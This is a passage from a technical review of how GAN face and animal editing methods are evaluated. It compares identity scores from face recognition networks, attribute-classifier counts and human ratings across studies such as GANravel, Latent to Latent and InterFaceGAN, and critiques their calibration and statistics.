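
Even when two methods edit the same attribute, one can score better on identity by changing that attribute less. Doubinsky and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared their balanced directions with InterFaceGAN's. The table shows their identity similarities next to the re-scoring results for the same edits, with signs omitted.

| Edit | Method | Identity similarity | Target effect | Side effect on gender |
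|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, Progressive GAN | InterFaceGAN | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| | Balanced sample | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Glasses, Progressive GAN | InterFaceGAN | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| | Balanced sample | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Age, W | InterFaceGAN | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| | Balanced sample | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Glasses, W | InterFaceGAN | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| | Balanced sample | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

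In Progressive GAN, balancing increased identity similarity for both the age and glasses edits. The age result is more convincing because the edit changed age by nearly the same amount with and without balancing, while its side effect on gender fell by more than half. Some of the improvement for glasses may come from the balanced edit adding them less strongly.

In W, balancing lowered identity similarity. Doubinsky and colleagues suggest that this is probably because their directions had a stronger effect there, and they show an edit that produced dark sunglasses hiding much of the face. Their re-scoring results support this explanation for glasses but not for age, where both methods changed the target attribute equally. For age, it is more likely that the balanced direction lowered similarity by changing gender more (0.15 against 0.11), although such a small difference may not explain the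 whole drop. The edit may also have changed something that the four classifiers didn't cover.

Wu and colleagues avoided the difficulty by comparing identity at equal changes in the target attribute, as they had for Attribute Dependency. They plotted FaceNet distance against the change in the target logit, and their StyleSpace channels changed identity less than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN. They published curves but no table, so it is hard to tell whether the gaps were large compared with the distance between two ordinary photographs of the same person.

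### When the recogniser and the annotator disagree

*Latent to Latent*, by Khodadadeh, Ghadar and colleagues, replaces editing directions with a network that takes a latent code and a list of requested attribute changes and returns a new code. The paper compares this network with three older methods on eight attributes, measuring identity change by average cosine distance. The network had the lowest distance for baldness, beard, expression and gender, and tied for the lowest on pitch. GANSpace did better on age and very slightly better on glasses, and InterFaceGAN did better on yaw.

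Annotators also checked faces by eye, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared. The annotations cover 14 men and 20 women, each edited for age, facial hair and glasses, and record every attribute that changed, with "identity" as one of the options. The table shows the number of faces marked as having a changed identity next to the cosine distance for the same kind of edit.

| Edit | Measure | GANSpace | InterFaceGAN | StyleFlow | Latent to Latent |
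|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Cosine distance | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| | Identity changed, of 34 faces | 15 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Glasses | Cosine distance | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| | Identity changed, of 34 faces | 26 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Beard or facial hair | Cosine distance | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| | Identity changed, of 34 faces | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GANSpace preserved identity best on age and glasses when measured by cosine distance, but worst on all three edits when judged by eye. In the glasses edit, it put glasses on only 2 of the 34 faces, but 26 of the 34 looked like somebody else. StyleFlow put glasses on 32 faces and changed the identity of 3, yet its cosine distance was almost twice as high as GANSpace's. One plausible reason is that the glasses themselves moved the face embeddings of StyleFlow's images, while a person comparing the two pictures discounted them.

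Some of the disagreement could come from the set-up, because the distances were measured on a different set of 50 faces and the edits may have differed in strength. Khodadadeh and colleagues set each method's range of edit strengths by finding the most extreme edits in which a face detector still found a face. A method that still produces detectable faces under extreme edits gets a wider range, and if the averages cover that whole range, its distance will be higher. This may be why InterFaceGAN's expression edit had a larger distance (0.60) than its gender edit (0.54), although Shen and colleagues had found that smiles changed identity least. The check by eye was also small, and its outcome depends on how strictly the annotator interpreted "identity".

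Latent to Latent made 17 unwanted changes, including changes of identity, while the other three methods made between 63 and 68 each. Part of this lead comes from edits that did nothing. Latent to Latent doesn't add facial hair to women, and the annotations show a change in facial hair on just 1 of the 20 women, with no unwanted changes. StyleFlow changed the facial hair of 17 women and the apparent gender of 13. Without the women's facial hair edits, the count is still 17 for Latent to Latent and 55 to 59 for the others, so most of the lead comes from other edits.

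### Does a preserved identity mean a clean edit?

A person stays the same person after ageing, growing a beard, putting on glasses or closing their mouth. Evirgen and Chen's example of an entangled direction, which adds glasses but also ages the face and closes the mouth, could therefore pass a perfect test of identity. A recognition network that had fully learned its task would give the faces before and after the edit nearly the same embedding. Real networks still respond to age, which is partly why they are useful for detecting entanglement.

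An edit that leaves the image unchanged gets the best possible identity score. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), which evaluates commercial image editors for previewing cosmetic surgery, warns that a high score can mean the model didn't perform the edit, and interprets the score alongside measures of change inside and outside the requested region. In *LaTo*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of face images to train an editor and discarded those with abnormally high scores as probable copies, as well as those with scores low enough to suggest two different people.

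Face recognition can also easily miss small local changes. Suppose a lipstick edit adds earrings, which move the embedding by 0.03. That shift looks negligible next to the average distance of 0.29 between photographs of the same person, although anyone comparing the two images would notice the earrings at once. An attribute classifier for earrings would be much better at detecting the change.

The crop removes other side effects before the network receives the image. In one example from Khodadadeh and colleagues, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN changed the eyebrows, the lighting and the background while ageing a face. The recognition network receives little or none of the background and is trained to discount lighting, so of these three changes, only the one to the eyebrows is left to affect the score.

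A low score is ambiguous too. Some target attributes change identity by themselves, and a recognition system may also react to changes that people barely notice. *StyleID*, by Le and Carlsson, reverses the usual editing problem. It aims to hide who a person is while keeping the pose, expression, hair and other features. It chooses which parts of the latent code to change using a score that rises with the identity distance and falls with the change in 40 attribute predictions. The mildest of its target privacy levels calls for changes large enough to fool a recognition system but barely noticeable to a person. If such changes exist, an editing direction could also produce them by accident and lower the identity score.

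An average can hide failures on individual faces. Ten edits with a similarity of 0.7 each have the same mean as eight at 0.8 and two at 0.3, but in the second set two faces probably no longer look like the same person. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) therefore adds an identity match rate, the share of images whose similarity to the original person passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the match rates in this example would be 100% and 80%. The threshold has to suit the network. *Localize, Don't Beautify* plots 0.6 for ArcFace but calls it a heuristic, because a sensible value depends on the implementation, the preprocessing and how many false matches one will accept.

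Newer evaluations tend to treat identity as one score among several. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) measures face similarity over sessions of four edits, but uses a separate "Overediting Matrix" for unrequested changes, with Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash tracking the attributes. Using separate measures seems right, because the recogniser can detect a change of person that falls outside the attribute list, and the attribute measure can detect changes that leave the person recognisable.

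### Networks that both train and grade

An identity score is less informative if the editing method was trained to improve it. Khodadadeh and colleagues trained their network partly to reduce the distance between the FaceNet embeddings of the original and edited faces. This gives it an advantage on identity scores over the older methods in the comparison, which were not trained this way.

*LAFR* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged photographs of faces, found that adding an ArcFace-based loss to training improved the ArcFace-based identity score, as expected, but worsened the images' perceptual and structural quality. The paper calls this "metric leakage". Its explanation is that ArcFace is trained to be insensitive to lighting, pose and texture, so a model can do well on the ArcFace loss while getting those things wrong. The paper therefore uses ArcFace only for evaluation.

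Khodadadeh and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by evaluating with different features, which they say came from MTCNN. This is odd because MTCNN detects faces in an image and doesn't tell people apart. They may have meant a recognition network that comes packaged with the detector. Their average cosine and Euclidean values are consistent with embeddings of length 1, which FaceNet also produces, but that isn't enough to identify the network.

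Using a second recogniser is better than reusing the first, but it doesn't make the test independent. Leroy and colleagues found that the CelebA attributes ranked similarly in FaceNet and ArcFace by how much they shaped the embeddings. An editor that learns to avoid changes that affect FaceNet's embeddings will probably also avoid most of those that affect ArcFace's, but it can still make changes that neither recogniser detects.

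### Asking people whether two faces match

Khodadadeh and colleagues justify their FaceNet loss by saying that recognition networks closely match how people perceive identity. *FED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for editing facial expressions, tested this against human judgements of which edits preserved identity. ArcFace scores matched human choices more often than any other measure applied to the face region, but agreement ranged only from 0.54 to 0.66 across the measures, where guessing would score 0.5. These were expression edits by recent models, and many of the choices may have been close. Even so, a small difference in identity score between two methods is weak evidence that people would see the same difference.

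Liang and colleagues collected human judgements on a much larger scale. They edited each of 100 random faces into six versions, covering two genders and three racial groups. They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version, one at a time. This gave 12,000 pairs meant to show one person and 36,000 pairs meant to show two different people of the same race and gender. Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five.

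People generally agreed that the edited faces still showed the same person, but for a significant number of pairs they did not. Liang and colleagues attribute these to failed edits or ordinary differences in perception. It isn't always possible to tell which from the answers, because the annotators disagreed considerably with one another. The typical standard deviation was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close to the roughly 0.35 expected if people picked among the five answers at random, though Liang and colleagues call it good consistency. The average answer is steadier than any single one, and it is more reliable for comparing whole groups of edits than for deciding whether a particular edit changed the person.

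Annotators may also rely on cues that have little to do with the face. Liang and colleagues removed the backgrounds for this reason, but two images made from the same latent code often have nearly identical hair, which could lead annotators to call them the same person. Liang and colleagues found similar trends when they also removed the hair.

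## Both measures applied to the same edits: the GANravel face study

Attribute classifiers and face recognition networks miss different changes. If researchers score the same edits with both, they can at least check whether the two rank editing methods in the same order. Evirgen and Chen did this in the first user study of GANravel, their tool for cleaning up editing directions. Evirgen (2023), in *Exploring User-Centric Generative Models*, a doctoral dissertation, reports the same study. (It also corrects a list of p-values in the paper, which had seven entries for six tasks.)

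### The participants and their directions

Sixteen people from a local university used GANravel to edit StyleGAN2 faces. They had all programmed for at least five years, but none had used a GAN application before. Each person did three coarse tasks (adding glasses, making faces smile more and making them look older) and three fine ones (adding lipstick, making the eyes bigger and making the hair curlier). Each task took just under nine minutes on average.

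For the glasses task, a participant picks some faces with glasses and some without, and GANravel turns these examples into a direction. The participant tries the direction on several test faces and can then correct it in two ways. Changing the weights of the examples helps with side effects that involve the whole face, such as ageing. For local side effects, the participant can paint a mask over a region and choose whether to preserve or discard the edit there, for example keeping it around the eyes and discarding it around the mouth.

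Evirgen and Chen compared the results of the coarse tasks with directions from four other methods. They retrained InterFaceGAN for StyleGAN2, took the published directions for GANSpace and StyleFlow, and ran GANzilla's grouping procedure themselves. They had no comparable directions for the fine tasks.

This gave GANravel an advantage, because a person had looked at the edited faces and spent several minutes adjusting each of its directions. GANzilla also relies on a user's choices, but no participant used it in the face study. Evirgen and Chen liken GANravel's corrections to InterFaceGAN's projection, but they don't say whether they applied projection to the InterFaceGAN directions. Projection could have made a large difference, judging by the Progressive GAN results of Doubinsky's group.

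But the participants never saw the scores that Evirgen and Chen later used to grade their directions, so they can't have exploited errors in the grading networks.

### Equal detectability and equal target change

Evirgen and Chen chose the edit strengths as follows:

1. For each method and task, find the range of strengths over which VGG-Face, a face recognition network, still detects a face.
2. Divide the range into five intervals, which gives six strengths.
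3. Edit 1,000 reference faces at each of the six strengths.

The three coarse tasks produced 18,000 images per method. Evirgen and Chen then measured identity with FaceNet, because using VGG-Face for both jobs could have biased the scores.

Evirgen and Chen adapted the procedure from Khodadadeh and colleagues, whose edits range from strongly negative to strongly positive, but they probably used only the positive side. If half their images had moved away from the target, the success rates of around 70% reported below would have been hard to reach. If their range started at zero, one image in six would be an unedited face with a similarity of 1. Without that image, GANravel's average similarity for glasses would fall from 0.84 to 0.81, and StyleFlow's from 0.55 to 0.46. The order of the methods would stay the same, but the gaps would be wider.

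Calibrating by detectability prevents a method from scoring well just by taking tiny steps, because a weak direction gets a longer range of strengths. But it doesn't equalise the amount of target change. Suppose directions A and B both raise the glasses logit by half a standard deviation per unit of strength. A still gives a detectable face at strength 10, while B distorts the face too much for it to be detected beyond strength 4. With six evenly spaced strengths starting at zero, the average target change is 2.5 standard deviations for A and 1 for B. Identity preservation is therefore measured on much stronger edits for A than for B, because A damages the face less.

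In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) instead compare how well methods preserve identity when the target attribute changes by the same amount. Their method edits a face recognition embedding directly, and they compare it with two image editors, including StyleCLIP, which edits StyleGAN images from text. For each method, they vary the edit strength, use CLIP to score the gain in the target attribute, and plot identity similarity against that gain. At a gain of 0.93 for eyeglasses, similarity was 0.90 for SCOUT and 0.71 for StyleCLIP.

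The results for another attribute, "East Asian", show why the matching matters. At the end of its curve, StyleCLIP had a gain of 0.71 and a similarity of 0.12, while SCOUT had a gain of 0.53 and a similarity of 0.76. Those two endpoints alone can't show how much of SCOUT's higher similarity comes from making a smaller change. (SCOUT also has an advantage that matching can't remove. Its similarity compares embeddings before any image exists, whereas StyleCLIP's edits have to pass through an image and back into the recognition network.)

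For facial expressions, *FED-Bench* divides the amount of change an editor made by the amount shown in a reference image of the correct edit. A ratio far below 1 means the editor changed too little, and one far above 1 means it changed too much. This ratio agreed with human judgements of the amount of expression change 74% of the time. Evirgen and Chen had no such reference images.

### The identity scores

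The table gives the average cosine similarity between the FaceNet embeddings of the reference and edited faces. The figures after ± appear to be standard deviations.

| Method | Glasses | Smile | Age | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANravel | 0.84 ± 0.19 | 0.86 ± 0.18 | 0.67 ± 0.23 | 0.79 |
| InterFaceGAN | 0.74 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.13 | 0.60 ± 0.21 | 0.71 |
| GANSpace | 0.65 ± 0.21 | 0.76 ± 0.15 | 0.42 ± 0.34 | 0.61 |
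| GANzilla | 0.58 ± 0.22 | 0.71 ± 0.22 | 0.45 ± 0.39 | 0.58 |
| StyleFlow | 0.55 ± 0.24 | 0.69 ± 0.15 | 0.48 ± 0.40 | 0.57 |

GANravel came first and InterFaceGAN second on all three tasks. On the fine tasks, GANravel scored 0.84 for lipstick, 0.85 for bigger eyes and 0.73 for curlier hair.

The scores varied a lot, especially for age. StyleFlow's had a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.40, when the highest possible standard deviation for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean is about 0.50. Many of its scores must therefore have been close to 0 or 1, with few near the average. Some of this variation probably comes from mixing weak and strong edits of the same face.

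Evirgen and Chen warn against comparing identity scores between tasks. Such comparisons can be misleading because the fine tasks had a slightly higher average similarity than the coarse tasks (0.81 against 0.79), but the fine edits changed more attributes according to the attribute classifier.

### Attributes lost and found

Evirgen and Chen considered using a separate classifier for each attribute and comparing its internal features before and after the edit, but training that many classifiers would have been too costly. Instead they used FAN, which He, Fu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Harnessing Synthesized Abstraction Images to Improve Facial Attribute Recognition*. FAN labels each of the 40 CelebA attributes as present (1) or absent (0), and Evirgen and Chen computed three percentages from its labels:

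- **Success** is the share of edited images in which FAN detects the target attribute.
- **Lost** is the number of labels that change from 1 to 0, divided by 40.
- **Found** is the number of labels that change from 0 to 1, divided by 40.

Multiplying the percentages lost and found by 40 gives the number of attributes in each group. For GANravel, 3.41% lost is 1.4 attributes and 4.59% found is 1.8, so the average edit changed 3.2 of the 40 labels.

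| Method | Success | Lost | Found | Attributes changed per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANravel | 74.8% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 3.2 |
| InterFaceGAN | 72.3% | 6.3% | 8.8% | 6.1 |
| GANSpace | 69.7% | 8.7% | 10.1% | 7.5 |
| GANzilla | 67.0% | 12.1% | 10.3% | 9.0 |
| StyleFlow | 69.1% | 12.0% | 13.9% | 10.3 |

These totals may include the target attribute itself, which would add at most one intended change per edit for every method. They can also count one visible change twice. For example, when black hair turns gray, the face can lose the label for black hair and gain the label for gray hair.

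The success rates partly make up for the calibration. GANravel had the highest success rate and the fewest changed attributes, so its low totals didn't come from failed edits. But success is also a yes-or-no label, so faint frames and thick sunglasses count equally once FAN detects them.

Evirgen and Chen found no statistically significant difference in success between the methods. This doesn't show that the methods were equally successful, because the spreads were large (±13 points for GANravel and ±36 for GANzilla). GANravel and InterFaceGAN had significantly lower lost and found rates, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.04.

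It isn't clear what the spreads describe. If each image is scored as a success or a failure and 75% are successes, the standard deviation across images is 43 points. GANravel's spread of 13 points must therefore describe averages over several images, perhaps one average per face or per participant. The strength of the statistical evidence depends on how many of these averages were independent.

### How many changes could be classifier errors?

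FAN has a mean accuracy of 91.8% on CelebA, so it gets about 3.3 of the 40 labels wrong per photograph on average. That is slightly more than the total number of labels that changed in the average GANravel edit.

An error affects the lost and found rates only if it appears in just one of the two images. If FAN's errors before and after an edit were independent, each label would have a probability of about 2 × 0.082 × 0.918 = 0.15 of changing by mistake. That would produce about 6 false changes per edit, nearly twice GANravel's total. Many of the errors must therefore have been the same in both images, which is plausible for two very similar faces. The number of false changes that remained is unknown. Evirgen and Chen could have estimated it by scoring pairs of images that differed only in fine texture, as Wu and colleagues did for Attribute Dependency.

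Accuracy also differs widely between attributes, which the mean doesn't show. FAN is 99.7% accurate on eyeglasses and 87.8% accurate on narrow eyes. High accuracy means little for rare attributes. He et al. point out that a classifier that never detects baldness would be 97.9% accurate on it. FAN's recall is 78%, so it misses roughly one in five of the attributes labeled as present.

Like Han and colleagues' curve, the lost and found rates count labels, so they miss any change that doesn't cross one of FAN's thresholds. They also depend partly on how close the reference faces were to those thresholds.

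*Flux-Sculptor* (2025), a paper on text-driven portrait editing, also scores editing and preservation with a CelebA classifier, whose mean accuracy is 91.8%. It compares the edited portrait with the source portrait's original labels, so any classifier error on the source counts as an unwanted change. An unedited portrait would score only about 92% for preservation. Evirgen and Chen compare the classifier's output before and after the edit, so an unedited face shows no change.

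### The two measures rank the methods in the same order

Average identity similarity and the total number of changed attributes rank the five methods in the same order: GANravel, InterFaceGAN, GANSpace, GANzilla, StyleFlow. Two unrelated rankings of five methods would match completely about one time in 120.

But the rankings aren't independent, because they come from the same images. A stronger edit tends to lower identity similarity and flip more labels. So the two measures could agree because some methods edited faces more strongly than others, even if all five were equally entangled.

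The exact match in rankings is also fragile. GANzilla and StyleFlow differ by less than 0.01 in average similarity, and a slightly different set of faces could reverse their order. For age alone, StyleFlow has a higher similarity than GANzilla or GANSpace. Counting only lost attributes would put GANzilla last. The evidence that GANravel and InterFaceGAN beat the other three is much stronger than the evidence for the order of those three.

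Even InterFaceGAN's second place depends on the study. Khodadadeh and colleagues tested three of the same methods on similar edits, also calibrated by detectability. The table shows the GANravel study's similarities as cosine distances, so lower is better in every row.

| Edit | Study | InterFaceGAN | GANSpace | StyleFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | GANravel | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| | Latent to Latent | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
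| Smile or expression | GANravel | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| | Latent to Latent | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Age | GANravel | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| | Latent to Latent | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

InterFaceGAN is the best of the three on every edit in one study and the worst on every edit in the other. The studies used different networks to set the strengths and measure identity, different faces, and different versions of the InterFaceGAN directions. Any of these could have contributed to the reversal.

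In a third comparison, Abdal and colleagues edited real photographs with StyleFlow, InterFaceGAN and GANSpace. For expression edits, StyleFlow and InterFaceGAN had almost the same cosine similarity (0.964 and 0.963). When the edit changed lighting, pose and expression together, StyleFlow scored 0.941 and InterFaceGAN 0.765. StyleFlow's last place in the GANravel study therefore doesn't show that it generally preserves identity badly. In all three papers, the researchers' own method did well, which is another reason not to rely on any one ranking.

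### Before and after the participants' corrections

Evirgen and Chen saved the first and final directions each participant tested and scored both with FAN. This comparison doesn't depend on how well they set up the other methods. The table gives the final score minus the first, in percentage points.

| Task | Success | Lost | Found | Reduction in attributes changed per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
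| Glasses | +0.3 | −7.6 | −5.8 | 5.4 |
| Smile | +0.6 | −4.7 | −3.0 | 3.1 |
| Age | +0.4 | −7.0 | −4.0 | 4.4 |
| Lipstick | +1.1 | −8.0 | −6.1 | 5.6 |
| Bigger eyes | +1.4 | −6.6 | −7.7 | 5.7 |
| Curlier hair | +0.6 | −5.9 | −5.8 | 4.7 |

On the coarse tasks, the first directions changed about 7.5 attributes per edit, the same as GANSpace's, and the final ones changed 3.2. The participants reduced the side effects with almost no change in the success rate.

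The study's best evidence that the corrections worked is that all 12 lost and found rates fell, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. None of these is below the threshold of about 0.004 that a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests requires. Evirgen and Chen used the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the first and final directions as unrelated groups. A test that paired each participant's two directions might have given stronger results. They compared the first and final directions only with FAN, so the comparison doesn't show whether identity improved as well.

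Participants typically reached 90% of their best result within four or five corrections, and nearly three-quarters of the first five corrections were changes to the weights. They also learned to choose better examples. After the first three tasks, their initial directions were 41% less entangled by the classifier measure, and they spent 13% longer choosing the images. One participant couldn't find enough men with curly hair, so they used mostly women as both positive and negative examples. This keeps gender out of the direction much as a balanced sample would, although a direction found mostly from women's faces may work less well on men.

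### What the participants noticed

The participants rated GANravel on a seven-point scale in an interview after the tasks. All 16 gave a six or seven for their success in finding the requested directions. Fifteen rated their success in disentangling those directions above four, and one gave a three. Fifteen rated the tool's ease of use at five or higher. These ratings show that the participants were satisfied, but they were judging their own work and had no other method to compare GANravel with. A better test would have been to have the faces judged by people who didn't know which method had made each edit.

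Their comments are more useful than the ratings for understanding what the two measures might miss. One participant noticed subtle changes in gaze direction and chin roundness but tried to ignore them and fix the obvious problems first. CelebA has no label for gaze, so FAN couldn't record the gaze change directly. Another participant sometimes saw that "the face looked like someone else" but didn't know how to correct it. The participant could have used an identity score to confirm the problem, but not to find which part of the face to fix.

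Some participants wanted numerical scores while they worked, and Evirgen suggests adding measures such as facial identity to a future version. These scores could help users notice side effects. But users would then choose directions partly for their identity scores, so researchers would need a different measure to evaluate the results fairly.

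## Evidence from animal images, where no face recogniser or attribute list exists

In their second GANravel study, on dogs, Evirgen and Chen measured whether each edited dog still looked like the same breed, because they had no standard recognition network or attribute labels like those for human faces.

### The dog meme study

Sixteen new participants used GANravel and GANzilla to make dog memes, each with two pictures side by side and a caption. The pictures came from FastGAN, a GAN designed for small training sets. Evirgen and Chen trained it on AFHQ Dog, a collection of dog portraits. FastGAN has no style values, so they described each image by the average value of every feature map and defined the directions over these averages.

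Each participant made two memes with each tool, in an order that varied from person to person. They then used GANravel to clean up directions they had found with GANzilla.

The scoring used two networks. A dog detector, trained on photographs from Kaggle's Dogs vs. Cats competition, set the range of edit strengths, as VGG-Face had in the face study. A breed classifier, trained on the Oxford pets data, embedded the dog before and after the edit, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

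| How participants made the direction | Breed similarity |
|---|---|
| GANravel | 0.91 ± 0.12 |
| GANzilla | 0.45 ± 0.32 |
| GANzilla, then GANravel | 0.90 ± 0.15 |

Evirgen and Chen used a Friedman-Nemenyi test, which compares how the three conditions rank for each participant. Only GANzilla differed significantly from the others (p = 0.02 after Bonferroni correction). Its large spread suggests some edits left the breed unchanged while others changed it almost completely.

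GANravel's lead over GANzilla is hard to interpret because participants chose their own edits. When the tool couldn't produce the intended change, one participant reported, "got inspired by what I could find". People may therefore have made different kinds of edits with the two tools, and some kinds alter a dog's breed more than others.

The rise from 0.45 to 0.90 is better evidence because both scores start from the same GANzilla directions. The participants' comments also support it. One participant sometimes saw the breed change and said this got much better after balancing the example dogs.

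The dog study did not score the target attribute, so breed similarity could have risen because cleaning up a direction also removed part of the intended change. This is less worrying given that participants' corrections barely affected the success rate in the face study.

The dog detector doesn't make up for the lack of a face recogniser and attribute list. The Kaggle photographs are labelled only as dog or cat, so the detector may have classified badly distorted animals as dogs as long as they looked more like dogs than cats.

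### What breed similarity misses

A breed classifier learns to give similar embeddings to all dogs of one breed. An edit could replace a Dalmatian with another Dalmatian that has different spots and still score close to 1. The score can therefore reveal a change of breed, but it is weak evidence that the individual dog stayed the same.

A breed classifier is also a poor test for changes in pose or expression. Edits that rotate a dog's head often open its mouth too, but dogs of every breed open their mouths, so a good breed classifier should largely ignore that change.

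The score can also penalise an edit that changes only the intended attribute. Upright ears are a clue to a dog's breed, so raising the ears alone may lower the similarity. One participant found that masking the ears changed the breed, and used GANravel's discard feature instead.

Evirgen and Chen present the dog results as complementary to their face results because better models are available for faces, which seems right. The dog study supports the claim that, with another generator, GANravel can reduce one large side effect, but it can't show that the resulting directions change only one attribute.

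### Object detectors for size and position

Some edits to animal images are easier to measure because their targets are geometric. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) looked for directions that zoom in on an object or shift it across the picture in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*. They worked mainly with BigGAN, which generates images in 1,000 categories, including many animals.

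They ran an object detector on the images and kept the most confident box for the intended category. The box's area, as a share of the image, measures zoom, and the coordinates of its centre measure position. These units are much easier to interpret than a logit. Along the shift directions, for example, the most common position of the centre ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 of the image's width or height.

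Jahanian and colleagues could use only categories that the detector recognised and images in which it found the object. Images in which an edit makes the animal unrecognisable may therefore be left out of the average instead of counting against the direction. For some comparisons, they also generated less varied images to make detection easier.

Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, used the same kind of detector to measure a side effect of zooming in. BigGAN places small Labradors almost anywhere in the picture but large ones mostly in the centre, so enlarging the dog also tends to move it towards the middle, much as ageing a face tends to add glasses.

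To reduce this, they changed the path through the latent space. Latent codes of equal length lie on a sphere. A path along a great circle towards the zoom direction keeps the code's length constant but also changes its components along other directions, including those that control position. They replaced the great circle with a smaller circle, along which only the zoom component and the component with the weakest visible effect change.

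On this smaller circle, the average sideways shift was 0.01 of the image width, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the other three paths tested. If these are signed averages, shifts to the left and right would partly cancel. The dogs also ended up slightly smaller, with an average area of 0.76 compared with 0.80 to 0.85.

The weaker zoom is unlikely to explain the smaller shift. If the shift grows in proportion to the area gained, the dogs would need to have started with an average area of about 0.75 to account for the drop from 0.06 to 0.01, and that would leave almost no zoom to measure. However, Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues chose categories in which size and position were strongly coupled, so the side effect may be smaller in a typical category.

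A detector's box doesn't describe the animal inside it. If zooming in turned a Labrador into a golden retriever, the box's area and position could be the same as if the breed hadn't changed. Breed similarity would probably detect the change in breed but not the sideways shift, so the two measures would work well together.

### Segmentation overlap

Wu and colleagues measured which part of an image each StyleSpace channel affects. They used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a category such as wheel or window, and followed these steps:

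1. Generate an image and divide it into labelled regions on a 32 × 32 grid.
2. Calculate how strongly each cell of the grid responds to a tiny change in the channel.
3. For each region, select the most responsive cells in the whole image, taking as many cells as the region contains.
4. Measure how far the selected cells overlap with the region.

If M is the set of cells in the region and R is the set of selected cells, the score is

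overlap = |R ∩ M| / |M|²

The square gives small regions more weight. A perfect overlap scores 0.1 for a region of 10 cells but 0.01 for a region of 100.

Wu and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 images. They counted a channel as local if the same region had the highest overlap in most of the images and no other region came first more than half as often.

| Generator trained on | Feature-map channels | Local channels | Share |
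|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% |

About a third of the local car channels acted on windows and 27% on wheels. The largest group of local bedroom channels acted on the bed. The lower shares for cars and bedrooms don't necessarily mean that those generators are more entangled, because the count also depends on how the segmentation network divides the image.

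Step 3 hides weak side effects. A channel that strongly changes the wheels and faintly changes the whole background can score the same as one that changes only the wheels. The overlap also can't separate changes within the same region, such as a wheel becoming both larger and darker. Wu and colleagues judged by eye which local channels made a meaningful change, and they call the resulting count subjective.

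The same method could test whether an ear edit also changed a dog's muzzle, if a segmentation network separated ears, muzzle and coat. It would be less useful for edits that turn the head, because they change nearly every region at once.

### Recognising directions and rating them by eye

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, proposed two measures that need no image labels. One is direction-recognition accuracy, which is how often a network correctly predicts which of K directions produced an edit, given the images before and after it. Their method trains this network and the directions together, so that the directions' effects become easy to tell apart.

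For the second measure, eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision rated each direction after seeing it applied to ten random images over a range of strengths. A direction passed if it worked consistently and changed a single factor that was easy to interpret. The rating therefore covers both things Evirgen and Chen mean by entanglement, that a direction changes too much and that it works only on some images.

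The table gives the recognition accuracy, followed by the share of positive ratings.

| Directions | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.46 / 0.06 | 0.85 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.19 |
| Coordinate axes | 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.22 | 0.66 / 0.66 |
| Learned | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.99 / 0.26 | 0.90 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.69 |

The learned directions score highest on both measures for every generator, but recognition accuracy is a poor measure of entanglement, because a direction that always adds glasses and ages the face is entangled but easy to recognise. For anime faces, the network correctly identified random directions 85% of the time, yet none of them received a positive rating.

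Accuracy also depends on the number of directions. When Voynov and Babenko increased K from 15 to 120 for BigGAN, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.85 while the share of positive ratings rose from 0.30 to 0.69. Telling 120 directions apart is harder even if each is cleaner. (They also note that large sets often contain duplicates.)

The human rating is closer to what an editor wants to know, and it would work for dogs without any new dataset. But it is a yes-or-no judgement, so it doesn't measure the size of a side effect, and people can easily overlook a small one. On BigGAN, the learned directions also score only slightly higher than the coordinate axes, 0.69 against 0.66.

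### Networks that recognise individual animals

Better alternatives to breed similarity have appeared since the GANravel study. For *PetFace*, Shinoda and Shiohara (2024) collected about a million photographs of 257,484 animals from 13 families, including dogs, cats and rabbits, and used them to train face recognition networks with ArcFace.

They tested these networks on pairs of photographs of animals absent from the training set. The score is the AUC, the probability that a pair of photographs of the same animal gets a higher similarity than a pair of two different animals. Guessing would score 50%. The table compares their network for all 13 families with three others: a standard ImageNet classifier, CLIP, and MegaDescriptor, which was trained on 33 earlier animal identification datasets.

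| Network | Dogs of any breed | Dogs of the same breed |
|---|---|---|
| PetFace | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| ImageNet | 97.2% | 85.0% |
| MegaDescriptor | 93.8% | 86.3% |
| CLIP | 91.9% | 80.8% |

The ImageNet classifier seems almost as good as PetFace except when both dogs are the same breed, so much of its apparent ability to recognise individual dogs must come from telling breeds apart. A network that had learned only breeds would score about 50% in the last column, so breed similarity is a weak substitute for identity.

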